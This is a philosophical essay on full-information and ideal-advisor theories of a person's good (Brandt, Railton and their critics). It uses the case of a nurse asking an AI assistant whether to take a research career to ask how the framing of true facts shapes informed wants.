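# Full-information and ideal-advisor accounts of a person's good when an AI supplies the information

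## Why a person's actual wants may not show what is good for her

Philosophers use "a person's good", like "well-being" and "welfare", to mean whatever makes her life go well for her. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person is what she would want, for herself as she now is, if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without error. The two best-known versions come from Richard Brandt, who looked to the desires that survive repeated exposure to the facts, and Peter Railton, who looked to what an informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. They published these accounts in the 1970s and 1980s, and the fully informed person in them was hypothetical. People now take questions about their own lives to AI systems that produce relevant facts in seconds, which gives the old dispute about what is good for a person a practical side.

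### What "good for" means

A donation to a development charity may be morally good and may benefit the people who receive the help, but whether it is good for the giver is a further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses this case to distinguish a person's good from moral value. Similarly, a nurse who stays in a job because her patients need her may be doing the right thing while making her own life worse.

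The question is also about what is good for her in itself, rather than what is useful for getting something else, as money and a driving licence are.

There are three standard kinds of theory about what is good for a person. Hedonists hold that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and accomplishment, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because of her own attitudes towards them, and the attitude they usually mean is desire. Full-information accounts are a form of subjectivism.

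Subjectivists and objective-list theorists disagree about someone who has no interest in friendship. If friendship is on the objective list, friends would still make his life better. A subjectivist denies this, and Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds the denial at least as plausible as the objectivist's claim. He writes that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that leave her unimpressed and always will. Much of the appeal of subjectivism comes from that thought. The theory also looks simple to apply, since finding out what is good for someone would only require finding out what she wants.

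### Where actual wants go wrong

People can want something because they are mistaken about what it is. The most famous example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Williams was writing about reasons for action, but the example also applies to well-being, since drinking the petrol would do the man no good even though he wants to drink what is in the bottle.

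A defender of actual wants can reply that the man really wants gin and is mistaken about how to get it. Williams himself allowed the desire to be described either as a desire for gin or as a desire for the contents of this bottle. If only the things a person wants for their own sake count towards her good, the desire to drink the petrol doesn't count, and neither do many other desires based on everyday errors. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a man who prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes that he would otherwise miss the seven o'clock train. He doesn't want to leave at six for its own sake, so correcting his belief would remove the preference without changing anything he cares about.

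Counting only what a person wants for its own sake does not resolve every case. Heathwood imagines himself craving a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the restriction does not exclude this want. In Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible, and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage for its own sake, so her mistake is not about how to reach some further goal.

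In Sobel's other case, he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it if he tried it. If only what a person actually wants were good for her, pineapple would not be good for him, which seems wrong. So a person's actual wants can leave out things that would do her good, as well as include things that would not. Removing wants from the list fixes only the second problem.

### Informed wants as the repair

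The obvious remedy is to ask what the person would want if she knew better. The classic statement of this idea comes from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that if we explain "good" in terms of desire, we should look to what someone would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. In the modern version, as Heathwood states it, what is good in itself for us is getting what we would want if we knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts.

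That formula includes "vividly appreciated" because of cases like the pineapple. A person can recite its sugar content and acidity without wanting any, since the fact that matters is how it tastes. Williams made a similar point about larger choices. A person may favour some development because he has not imagined concretely enough what it would be like, and lose the desire once he does. Imagination can also create a new desire. Information can therefore change what people want for its own sake, as well as correct their mistakes about how to get what they already want.

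Limiting the information to non-evaluative facts keeps the account from being circular. If the facts included "this life would be better for you", the informed person would be reading off an answer that something else had already fixed. Greaves and Lederman similarly rule out any condition of rationality that rests on a prior claim about what is objectively worthwhile, such as the claim that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. A subjectivist may still give a person all the non-evaluative facts about such a life.

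With this remedy, the account gives the right result in each case. The man who learns that the bottle holds petrol no longer wants what is in it. The woman who sees the marriage as it would really be probably no longer wants it, and Sobel wants pineapple once he has its taste in mind. Sobel also thinks the remedy fits the spirit of subjectivism, because a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. The woman, for example, wants a marriage that she would not actually get. David Enoch disputes whether this is enough to justify idealization, the step from a person's actual attitudes to those she would have under improved conditions.

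Loughran, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, traces the view's appeal to two intuitions. One is that information generally improves desires, which is why "you didn't know about the allergy" is a fair criticism of a choice. The other is that a person's good must be connected in some way to what moves her. Informed desires seem to satisfy both.

Some subjectivists, such as Heathwood, think an account based on actual desires doesn't need this repair. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who craves it, but bad for him all things considered because the sickness will frustrate so many of his other desires, including his desires not to feel sick and to go hiking. If so, the allergy case is no objection to the actual-desire account. The account also has the advantage of not depending on whether full knowledge would remove the craving, which it might not, since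 people with allergies do miss cherries. The pineapple case can be answered in a similar way. Perhaps all along Sobel wanted a taste he would enjoy, and pineapple is merely a means to one. Sobel discusses a view like this, which he credits to Donald Hubin, and concedes that it may give verdicts as good as those of the informed-desire account.

The contest is close for pie and fruit, but less close when the choice is between whole lives. Someone deciding whether to change careers may have no settled want that the two careers are competing ways to satisfy. She wants to be useful, to be near her family and to do harder work, and how much she wants each may depend on what she finds out. Adding up satisfied desires does not obviously help either, since each life would bring its own desires. Heathwood notes that desire theorists could instead look at her desires about her life as a whole and count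 as best the life she most wants to lead. But a person is likely to form a desire about a whole life without knowing much about that life, so the case for asking what she would want if informed looks strong here.

### Constituting and tracking

Two people can agree that informed wants matter and still disagree about why. One may think a person's informed wants are evidence of what is good for her, while the other thinks they determine what is good for her. Exit polls and votes differ in the same way. A properly conducted exit poll shows who won an election, but a poll can be wrong because the result doesn't depend on it. The votes determine the winner, so they can't be wrong about who won, even if the voters chose foolishly.

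If Lena, a nurse whose decision is described below, would want a certain job once she knew all about it, a hedonist can take that as decent evidence that she would enjoy it. On the hedonist's view, the enjoyment is what would make the job good for her. Objective-list theorists can say the same about friendship or accomplishment. On either view, people who know what they are choosing tend to choose good things, but those things are not good because people choose them.

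Subjectivists make the stronger claim that the right sort of desire, in Sobel's words, "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for a person. On this view, her informed wants explain why something is good for her. It would not be enough for the two to coincide in every case, since a reliable poll can also match the votes without determining the result.

According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist in states of consciousness. They used what people would pay as a measure of their desires, and so as an indirect measure of welfare. Later in the twentieth century, their successors dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. Economists could use the same figures under either view, but only under the earlier one could figures that measured preferences accurately still be wrong about welfare.

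On the constituting view, a person's informed wants determine what is good for her, so there is no further standard to check them against. She can want the wrong thing for herself only if she was not fully informed or did not reason well.

### Lena and the ten facts

Lena works as a nurse in the small town where she grew up. She has an offer to train for a research career in a distant city, and one evening she asks an AI assistant whether she should go. As things stand she wants, mildly, to stay. The assistant has ten facts to offer, all of them relevant and, by stipulation, all true:

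1. The research post pays about a fifth less than her nursing job for the first four years.
2. Rents in the city are roughly twice what she pays now.
3. Most people who start the training finish it.
4. Fewer than half of those who finish are still in research ten years later.
5. Members of the research group spend most of the working day alone at a screen.
6. The group studies the disease that fills her own ward.
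7. Her ward will probably close within five years.
8. Her mother, who lives two streets away, will probably need daily care before then.
9. Most nurses who have made the same move describe the first year as lonely.
10. Five years on, most of those nurses say that they would do it again.

None of the ten is a statement about what would be good for Lena. After hearing them all, she could want either to go or to stay.

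Questions like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a sample of about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives, and about a quarter of that group asked about work and careers. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and one company's users are not a cross-section of the public, so the figures show little more than that asking an AI for such guidance is widespread.

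People also report acting on what they hear. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, had a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said that they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that much of the advice people reported following was minor. Still, more than 60% reported following even the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. In the longer run, those who had discussed personal matters were no better off on the study's measures of well-being than the hobby group.

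A subjectivist can accept that last result. On a full-information account, Lena's good depends on what she would want if she had all the relevant information, and ten sentences on a phone don't give her that. The assistant could estimate what she would want if she knew everything that bears on the choice, and base its recommendation on that. Or it could give her facts and let her form her own wants, in which case it has to choose which fact to give first, how to word each one, and when to stop. Suppose the share in Fact 4 is 45%. The fact is still true if it reads "more than four in ten are still in research ten years later". Facts 9 and 10 are true in either order.

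On a full-information account, what Lena would want if she were informed determines what is good for her and is not just evidence of it. Suppose an AI chooses how to inform her, and two complete and honest ways of doing so would leave her wanting different lives. There may then be no further fact about her good that favors one way over the other.

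## Brandt: desires that survive repeated exposure to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked how anyone could criticize a desire for something wanted for its own sake. David Hume had thought that reason can fault a passion only when it rests on a false supposition or when the person chooses means that won't work. Brandt thought that facts and logic could do more, because people who keep certain facts in mind often stop wanting what they wanted before. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if the process would produce it or if it would survive the process. A rational desire, in words that Murphy (1999) quotes, "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth".

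Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the resulting view of a person's good as the satisfaction of her rational desires. Only what she would rationally want for herself should count, though, because she can also rationally want a stranger to recover from an illness, and that recovery may do nothing for her own good.

### How the therapy works

In what Brandt calls "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. The process needs no therapist, and Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns against confusing it with the clinical school of the same name. Brandt drew on research into methods that changed what patients did and wanted, but kept only the part in which the patient faces facts and logic.

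Brandt limits the information to what is available to Lena, which includes the accepted science of her day, the principles of logic, and anything that public evidence supports, such as what other people report about themselves. Murphy points out that Brandt asks only for established facts, while Sidgwick and Railton ask for perfect or full information. Lena's therapy would therefore include the reports of nurses who have already moved, but not the closure of her ward if nobody yet has evidence that it will close.

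Brandt counts a fact as relevant if having it in mind would change how attractive the person finds some prospect, or how inclined she is to act, whether or not anyone judges that the fact ought to matter to her.

Brandt expected some desires to fade because of how he thought people acquire them. He relied on classical learning theory, in which people come to like or dislike a thing because it has occurred together with something pleasant or unpleasant. For example, a man of forty might still dislike the thought of playing the piano because his father lost his temper at every lesson. He doesn't expect anyone to shout at him now, so he has no false belief to correct. In cognitive psychotherapy, he would repeatedly imagine himself at the piano while reminding himself, in detail, that nobody is going to shout. The thought of playing would then occur without the shouting that made it unpleasant,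 and the dislike should weaken.

Brandt's conditions make sense on this picture. One reminder will not undo years of lessons, so the man has to repeat it. A faint reminder will have little effect, so it has to be vivid. He also has to think about his father's absence with the piano in mind, because thinking about it only while driving to work would leave the old association as it was. Other dislikes, such as the dislike of hunger, do not depend on an accidental pairing of this kind, so reflection would presumably leave them in place.

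A person need not learn anything new for her desires to change. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes someone who knows at twenty that she will be terrified of lung cancer at sixty, but sixty is too far away to worry her. If she brought that future fear to mind whenever she felt like starting to smoke, she might lose the desire.

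### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt names four kinds of desire that he expects the therapy to weaken or remove.

The first kind depends on a false belief. A student may have started wanting to be a doctor because she thought any other career would break her parents' hearts. She now wants it for its own sake, so learning that they wouldn't mind another career may not change the desire at once, as it would if medicine were only a way to please them. Brandt thinks the desire would weaken if she kept the truth in mind.

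Desires of the second kind come mostly from other people's attitudes rather than the person's own experience. Children pick up these attitudes when parents, teachers and friends praise some things and sneer at others. A boy who hears his family mock plumbers may grow up unable to consider the trade, though he would have enjoyed the work.

People acquire the third kind by generalizing from an untypical example. One dog bites a girl, and she dislikes all dogs for life.

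The fourth kind is a desire that early deprivation has made too strong. A man who grew up poor may keep wanting money long after he has more than he can use and it has stopped making him feel safe.

Lena's mild wish to stay in her town could have any of these histories. Her family may have always spoken of people who moved away as deserters, or she may have spent a miserable week in the city when she was twelve. If so, Brandt would expect the wish to weaken as she reflected. But if she wants to stay because she likes her evenings with her friends, the wish would probably survive.

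Piper objects that Brandt has confused conditioning with deliberation. In her view, undoing childhood associations may separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but it does not separate rational desires from irrational ones. Brandt could drop the word "rational" without much loss, since a theory of a person's good doesn't need it. But he would still have to explain why the desires that remain after this treatment should settle what is good for the person who has them.

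### Why the therapy is value-free and the definition is new

Brandt limits the information to non-evaluative facts, and the person must take it in without the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. If a respected doctor tells Lena that research is the nobler calling and she then wants to go, her new desire may come more from the doctor's opinion than from any fact about research. Brandt could not then use her desire to explain what is good for her, because someone else's view of what is good would have helped produce it.

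Sennett doubts that Brandt can draw this line. Many of the clinical methods Brandt cites combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because a relaxed patient is more receptive, so the methods' success doesn't show that the facts would work alone. Sennett adds that repetition, vividness and timing are not cognitive either. For example, someone who believes a fact after hearing it once doesn't believe it more correctly after hearing it forty times.

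The best answer is that Brandt is excluding other people's values, which prestige, praise and reward can convey but repetition doesn't. This explains most of Brandt's list, but not relaxation, since Lena learns nothing about whether research is better than nursing from being relaxed.

Brandt offered "rationally desired" as a reforming definition of "good", a proposal to replace the old word with a clearer one, and not as an analysis of what people mean by it. An analysis would have to match ordinary usage, but a competent speaker can agree that a desire would survive cognitive psychotherapy and still wonder whether its object is good. A reforming definition can depart from ordinary usage without being refuted by it, just as zoologists could stop counting whales as fish while sailors went on using the word the old way.

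According to Sennett, Brandt defended replacing "good" with "rationally desired" by making two claims. He claimed that people can use the new term to make every identifiable point they make with "good", without using any value word. He also claimed that they can use it to say things about desires that "good" is not flexible enough to express. Sennett finds the first claim suspicious, because Brandt could protect it by refusing to count as "identifiable" any point that the new term misses. R. M. Hare, for instance, had argued that moral language prescribes as well as describes, whereas saying that a desire would survive the therapy only describes it.

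Brandt can rightly reply that most people who discover that a desire rests on a mistake want to be rid of it, so the description will usually influence them. But the importance of the new term then depends on a further desire not to have mistaken desires, and a person who lacks that desire could accept everything Brandt says about her and carry on as before.

### Desires the facts cannot shift

Brandt accepted that a desire learned firmly enough in early life may resist every attempt to remove it, and that such a desire counts as rational, because his test depends only on whether the desire would survive repeated reflection. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends, knows exactly why, and still wants to drink. If reflection doesn't weaken the craving, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett suggests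 instead a third class of desires that are neither rational nor irrational because facts have no effect on them.

The case is less damaging to a theory of a person's good than it looks. The alcoholic also wants to be well and to have his family back. Those desires would survive reflection too, and together they probably outweigh the craving, so Brandt can say that drinking is bad for the alcoholic on balance. But he still has to say that drinking is good for the alcoholic in one respect, and that satisfying the craving is bad only because it frustrates his other desires. Heathwood accepted much the same conclusion about the man with the cherry allergy.

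The therapy might also remove too many desires. If people acquire all their desires through an accidental history of associations, enough reconditioning could perhaps extinguish any of them. Brandt answered, in a passage Piper quotes, that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that this draws no distinction, because "would" is still hypothetical. Her reply seems too quick. The claim that this sugar would dissolve in tea is also hypothetical, but it is still a fact about the sugar that anyone can test.

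A further objection applies even if the therapy removes the right desires. Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories go wrong because they take a causal approach. These theories are meant to capture the idea that information improves desires, but a fact can change a desire without giving the person any reason to change it. Sennett similarly notes that drugs and behavior modification also alter desires. A treatment's success in changing a desire does not show that the desire was a mistake.

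Piper describes two ways of reading Brandt. On the "democratic" reading, any desire that survives the therapy is rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the "elite" reading, a rational desire survives because the person, considering the facts, recognizes that it is rational. The elite reading avoids Loeb's objection, since the person is responding to reasons, but it abandons Brandt's theory. If she can recognize that a desire is rational, something other than its survival must make it rational, so the therapy would track her good without constituting it. Brandt therefore has to take the democratic reading, and the next two objections are aimed at it.

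### Velleman: one fact, several forms

Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that the facts alone do not determine what a person would want after the therapy. The same fact can be represented in different media, and each may affect her motivation differently.

Brandt's definition requires a person to represent the information in an ideally vivid way, but it doesn't specify which form to use. Lena, for example, knows that her mother will probably need daily care within five years. She could represent this as a sentence, a picture of her mother struggling with the buttons of a cardigan, or a timetable of visits. All three could be accurate, and she could go over any of them repeatedly and in detail. But the picture might leave her determined to stay, while the timetable might convince her that a paid carer and a monthly train ticket would be enough.

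Brandt wants desires to be influenced by facts and logic as much as possible, so he could say that she should use whichever form has the greatest effect. But a film of her mother would make her want to stay, and a film of patients with the disease that the research group studies would make her want to go. If every fact gets its most moving form, the result depends on which facts are moving on film, which puts a statistic like the share of trainees still in research after ten years at a disadvantage.

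Another suggestion is that the right form is the one closest to experience, so Lena would represent each life as it would be to live it. This is plausible for long days at a screen, but it does not help with probabilities, since nobody experiences a 45% chance of still being in research. She would experience one outcome or the other, so she would still have to decide how much to dwell on each.

The best reply is that if Lena went through every fact in every accurate form, many times over, she might end up with the same desires whichever form she began with. For some choices she probably would. The woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart would learn that they are incompatible from a letter, a film or a long weekend. But this is a prediction about psychology, and Brandt needs it to hold for the hard cases as well. Lena would also have to go through the forms in some order, which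 may affect the result.

Velleman's objection succeeds against the claim that the facts alone fix what a person would rationally want. Brandt could reply that a desire is rational only if it survives every accurate way of representing the facts. This position is coherent and would still give verdicts in easy cases, but it might imply that Lena rationally wants neither to stay nor to go.

### Gibbard: the diner and the digestive tract

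In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard objects to Brandt's reliance on vividness. Someone enjoying dinner might lose his desire to keep eating if he pictured digestion in detail. Everything he pictures is true and as vivid as Brandt could require, yet it would be odd to say that he has discovered something wrong with wanting dinner.

Brandt can't dismiss the digestion as irrelevant. Relevance on his definition is a matter of what changes a person's desires, and this does.

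There is also evidence that vividness distorts judgment. *Beyond the Obvious*, a psychology paper on mental imagery and decision-making, cites experiments in which people gave vivid information disproportionate weight. Psychologists usually treat this as a source of error when people are forming beliefs, and it is not clear why it should be an improvement when they are forming desires.

A defender of Brandt has two replies. The first is that the diner fails to meet Brandt's condition that all the relevant facts be vivid, because he pictures the digestion vividly but the food and the conversation only faintly. Miyazono discusses a principle from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu that gives this reply some support. It says that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly the person represents things associated with it. If so, making one side vivid gives it extra influence, and making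 both sides equally vivid should remove that advantage. But it is hard to say what "equally" means, because there is no obvious scale for comparing the vividness of a picture of stomach acid with that of the pleasure of a friend's joke.

The better reply is that Brandt asks whether a desire survives repeated reflection, and losing one's appetite for an evening doesn't mean losing the desire permanently. Medical students learn a great deal about digestion and still eat dinner. For most people the disgust would pass and the desire would return, so Brandt could still count it as rational.

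That handles the diner as most of us imagine him. But some people would be put off for years, and Brandt has to say that their desire to eat with friends was irrational while everyone else's was rational. He could accept this, since he thinks that people's rational desires differ, but it is hard to see what the squeamish diner got wrong. He had no false belief, nobody talked him into liking dinner, and he didn't generalize from one unusual meal. His desire fits none of Brandt's four kinds of mistake, yet the therapy would remove it. So Gibbard's example is a much weaker objection when applied to ordinary people, but it still shows that a desire can fail Brandt's test without being mistaken.

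### The person who treats herself

The phrase "therapeutic agency", from the title of Connie Rosati's paper on this part of Brandt's work, *Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency* (2000), fits the account well because the person is both therapist and patient. She decides to reflect, brings the facts to mind, and accepts whatever desires remain. Part of the theory's attraction is that no expert tells her what to want. If the resulting desires have authority over her, that is partly because they came from her own thinking.

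Lena's control over the process also creates a difficulty. Someone has to decide how long to dwell on each fact and in what form, and if the facts don't settle these questions, her existing desires probably will. She already leans towards staying, so if she runs her own therapy, she may spend longer on her mother than on the patients. Brandt could specify an ideal procedure for her to follow, but he would need to justify its details without appealing to any value, and the objections from Velleman and Gibbard suggest that he can't. Letting her follow whatever procedure she endorses is more in the spirit of self-treatment, but it works only if her endorsement is not itself one of the desires that needs treating.

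Another problem is that the therapy, even if it goes perfectly, may change what suits a person. Rosati (1995) groups Brandt with Railton as a defender of what she calls "Ideal Advisor" views, but Brandt's account has no advisor. It considers only what the person would want after the therapy. Suppose reflection would remove Lena's dread of living alone, and the treated Lena would want to go to the city. The actual Lena still has the dread, so if she goes, she may spend the first year miserable in a rented room, living a life that would have suited the treated Lena. Railton's version deals with this by asking what the informed Lena would want the actual Lena to want.

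## Railton: what an informed self would want the actual self to want

Brandt and Railton both refined an older idea. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, noticed that people want things they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. So he asked for a forecast that was emotional as well as intellectual. He also noticed that a choice can change what a person wants, so someone who ends up living "the life of a contented pig" may never regret it. He therefore suggested that a man's good on the whole is what he would want now, before the choice has changed him, if he could foresee and imagine the consequences of everything he might do. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applied a similar test to whole plans of life. He thought the principles of rational choice would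 leave a person with several plans, none better than the others, and that her good depends on which of these she would choose with "full deliberative rationality", knowing the relevant facts and having considered the consequences carefully.

### Why copying the informed self fails

What is good for a person can differ from what her informed self wants for herself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the times, but her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The simplest informed-self account, which equates a person's good with what her informed self wants for herself, would therefore imply that looking up the times does her no good.

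Copying can also recommend things the actual person has no use for. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who says he would get nothing out of caviar without first training his palate. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but it doesn't follow that giving some to the real Griffin would benefit him.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it when she explains how things are by asking how they would be under a condition that would change what she is trying to explain. For example, you would see the light on if you opened the fridge, but that doesn't mean the light is on while the door is closed. In the film case, the condition is that the person knows everything, which removes the ignorance that made looking up the times worthwhile.

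The solution is to let the informed self keep her knowledge but ask what she would want her actual self to want in the actual self's situation. She knows that her actual self is ignorant of the film times, so she wants her actual self to look them up. The informed Griffin knows that his actual self dislikes fish roe, so he probably doesn't want his actual self to have any. This version best fits Rosati's phrase "Ideal Advisor", because the informed self gives advice instead of setting an example. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, has the person ask what her fully informed self would "have me pursue".

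In the film case, the informed self knows that the film starts at ten past eight, so she might prefer her actual self to set off at half past seven without checking the times. This is not a serious problem for the account, because setting off at the right time by luck would get her to the film with less trouble. But it does mean that what is good for a person, on this account, is not always what it would be sensible for her to do given what she knows. Looking up the times is good for her because it is a reliable way of getting to the film.

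### The definition, clause by clause

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is the same person with full information and no failures of reasoning. His definition comes to this:

> X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want or seek X were A+ to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

"Good for A" means good in the non-moral sense, and Railton accepts that some people may need unattractive things in order to flourish. We can still object to them on moral or aesthetic grounds. The definition also allows for degrees, since A+ may want some things for A more than others. She may also see some good in an option that she would advise against on balance. If she finds several options equally appealing, they are equally good for A.

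A+ knows all the facts about A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, along with the laws that govern them. She has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which make her knowledge vivid as well as complete, and she never chooses bad means to her ends. Railton does not give her better values, because that would make the definition circular.

The phrase "want A to want" causes a small difficulty. Suppose a man with insomnia stays awake because he wants so badly to sleep. His informed self would want him to sleep but would not want him to want it, so the account implies that sleep isn't good for him, which is absurd. Adding "or to seek it" doesn't help, because trying to sleep also keeps him awake. Heathwood states the account in terms of what the informed self would want the actual self to *get*, which correctly implies that sleep is good for him and changes little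 in other cases.

The last clause, about A+ finding herself in A's position, explains why the informed self would want what is good for A at all. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares her to a man who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. We can learn about the man's own goals from this wish, but not about what is good for the neighbor. Similarly, an informed self might want the actual self to work hard while keeping a life of leisure for herself. Heathwood notes that she might even despise the actual self's ignorance and wish her ill. Stipulating that the informed self is benevolent would make the definition circular, because a benevolent person is someone who wants what is good for others.

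Railton's last clause avoids some of this trouble. The informed self is deciding what to want for a situation in which she imagines herself, so she can choose well out of self-interest, without needing benevolence. Railton admits, however, that she may be psychologically unable to set aside her present desires when she imagines being her actual self.

Shemmer gives an example in which this could matter. Suppose an informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, and imagining himself as an unbeliever again would probably only strengthen the wish. But the actual self does not share this faith and would find it unreasonable to convert, even if he knew what his informed self wanted. Shemmer proposes that the informed self should give only advice that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps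 on the word of someone he has good reason to trust. That would rule out the advice to convert, but it adds a standard of reasonableness beyond full information and efficient choice of means.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to feel better and settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to notice in oneself. Milk is difficult to digest and would worsen both his stomach trouble and his dehydration. Drinking plenty of clear liquid would soon improve his physical condition and help with his homesickness too.

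Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen to Lonnie without them. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, so copying his desires wouldn't help Lonnie. But if he considers being in Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear liquids instead of milk. Railton adds that he might at least want to act in a way that would satisfy that want. This addition matters because people can't always change tastes they learn are bad for them. Lonnie could make himself drink water while still longing for milk.

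The case illustrates the definition well, but it is an easy test of it. Lonnie already wants to settle his stomach, and he wants milk partly because he is mistaken about how to do that, like the man who mistakes petrol for gin. A theory that counted only what Lonnie wants for its own sake could also explain why he should drink water.

Lena's choice is a better test. Suppose again that the informed Lena has lost her dread of living alone and would happily take the research post herself. On the ideal-advisor account, she still has to consider the actual Lena's dread. If the dread would fade within a month, she might still want the actual Lena to go. If it would last for years, she might want the actual Lena to stay, or to go only if she could share a flat with other trainees. The account recommends a life that suits the actual Lena, but the informed Lena has to judge how much a bad first year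 matters.

### The facts behind the informed self's wish

According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of a set of facts about him and his circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. The same facts would lead Lonnie-Plus to that wish. Railton calls this set the "reduction basis". It includes Lonnie's tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of continued dehydration, and the effects and availability of different drinks.

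Railton explains the idea by comparing wanting with tasting. Sugar tastes sweet to people because of what sugar is like, what people are like, and the circumstances in which they taste it. Those facts are the reduction basis of its sweetness, and nobody has to know them to taste it. Similarly, facts about a person and his situation explain why he wants what he does, and further facts explain what he would want himself to want if he were informed.

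Railton says that Lonnie's interest in clear liquids explains why Lonnie-Plus has his wish, and not the reverse. He draws a second comparison, with radioactive decay. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. A perfectly informed person would be exactly 20% confident that it will, but the chance is explained by the laws of physics and the state of the sample, not by her confidence.

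This sounds more like tracking Lonnie's good than constituting it. If Lonnie-Plus is related to Lonnie's good as the informed person is to the uranium, his wishes are excellent evidence of what is good for Lonnie but don't determine it. That would be surprising for one of the best-known full-information accounts.

The comparison with sugar suggests a more subjectivist reading. The chemistry of sugar counts as the basis of sweetness only because it produces a certain sensation in creatures like us, whereas uranium would have the same chance of decaying even if nobody could form a belief about it. The facts about Lonnie's stomach are like the chemistry of sugar, in that they count as the basis of his good because someone with his psychology, if informed, would respond to them with a certain wish. His dispositions to want things are also part of that basis, so if they were different enough,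 different things would be good for him. On this reading Railton remains a subjectivist, although facts about the actual Lonnie, not the wishes of an imaginary person, make things good for him.

The choice between these readings matters if two equally informed versions of Lena would give her opposite advice. One of them could be wrong only if the informed self tracks Lena's good rather than determining it.

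Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the reduction basis cannot explain things that are good for a person in themselves. In the example, David feels miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment, and Zhuang assumes that listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that the informed David would want him to go. If we could tell only by already knowing that music is good for David, the account looks circular. If we infer it from his present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind and lacks the independence Railton wanted. If we infer it from a love of music that he would have only when informed, it is unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

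The first two parts of this argument aren't convincing. A definition isn't circular just because we can't work out what it implies in a particular case. We can define the number of grains of sand on a beach without being able to count them. And Railton meant that a person's good doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, not that it is independent of her psychology. He compares a person's interests to her weight and income, which depend partly on her past choices but don't change because she is wrong about them. David's love of music can be part of the reduction basis in the same way.

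The third part is harder to answer. If the festival would not interest David, the informed David, imagining himself there, would probably not want him to go. But the definition does not guarantee this, even though Railton also held, in a remark Heathwood quotes, that a person's good must connect with what she could find attractive if rational and aware.

### How wants drift towards interests

Railton's larger aim was to defend moral realism, which for him meant that moral judgments can be true or false and that natural facts make them so. He began with what is good for a person because he thought such facts could help explain what people do and how they feel. They would have to exist whether or not anyone believed in them, and to affect people's experience.

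Another traveler, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Both men did what they wanted, so that can't explain why they feel different. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants were closer to his interests. Tad may have known the standard treatment for dehydration or just been lucky. What either man believed makes no difference, since Lonnie could have been certain that milk was good for him and still have felt worse.

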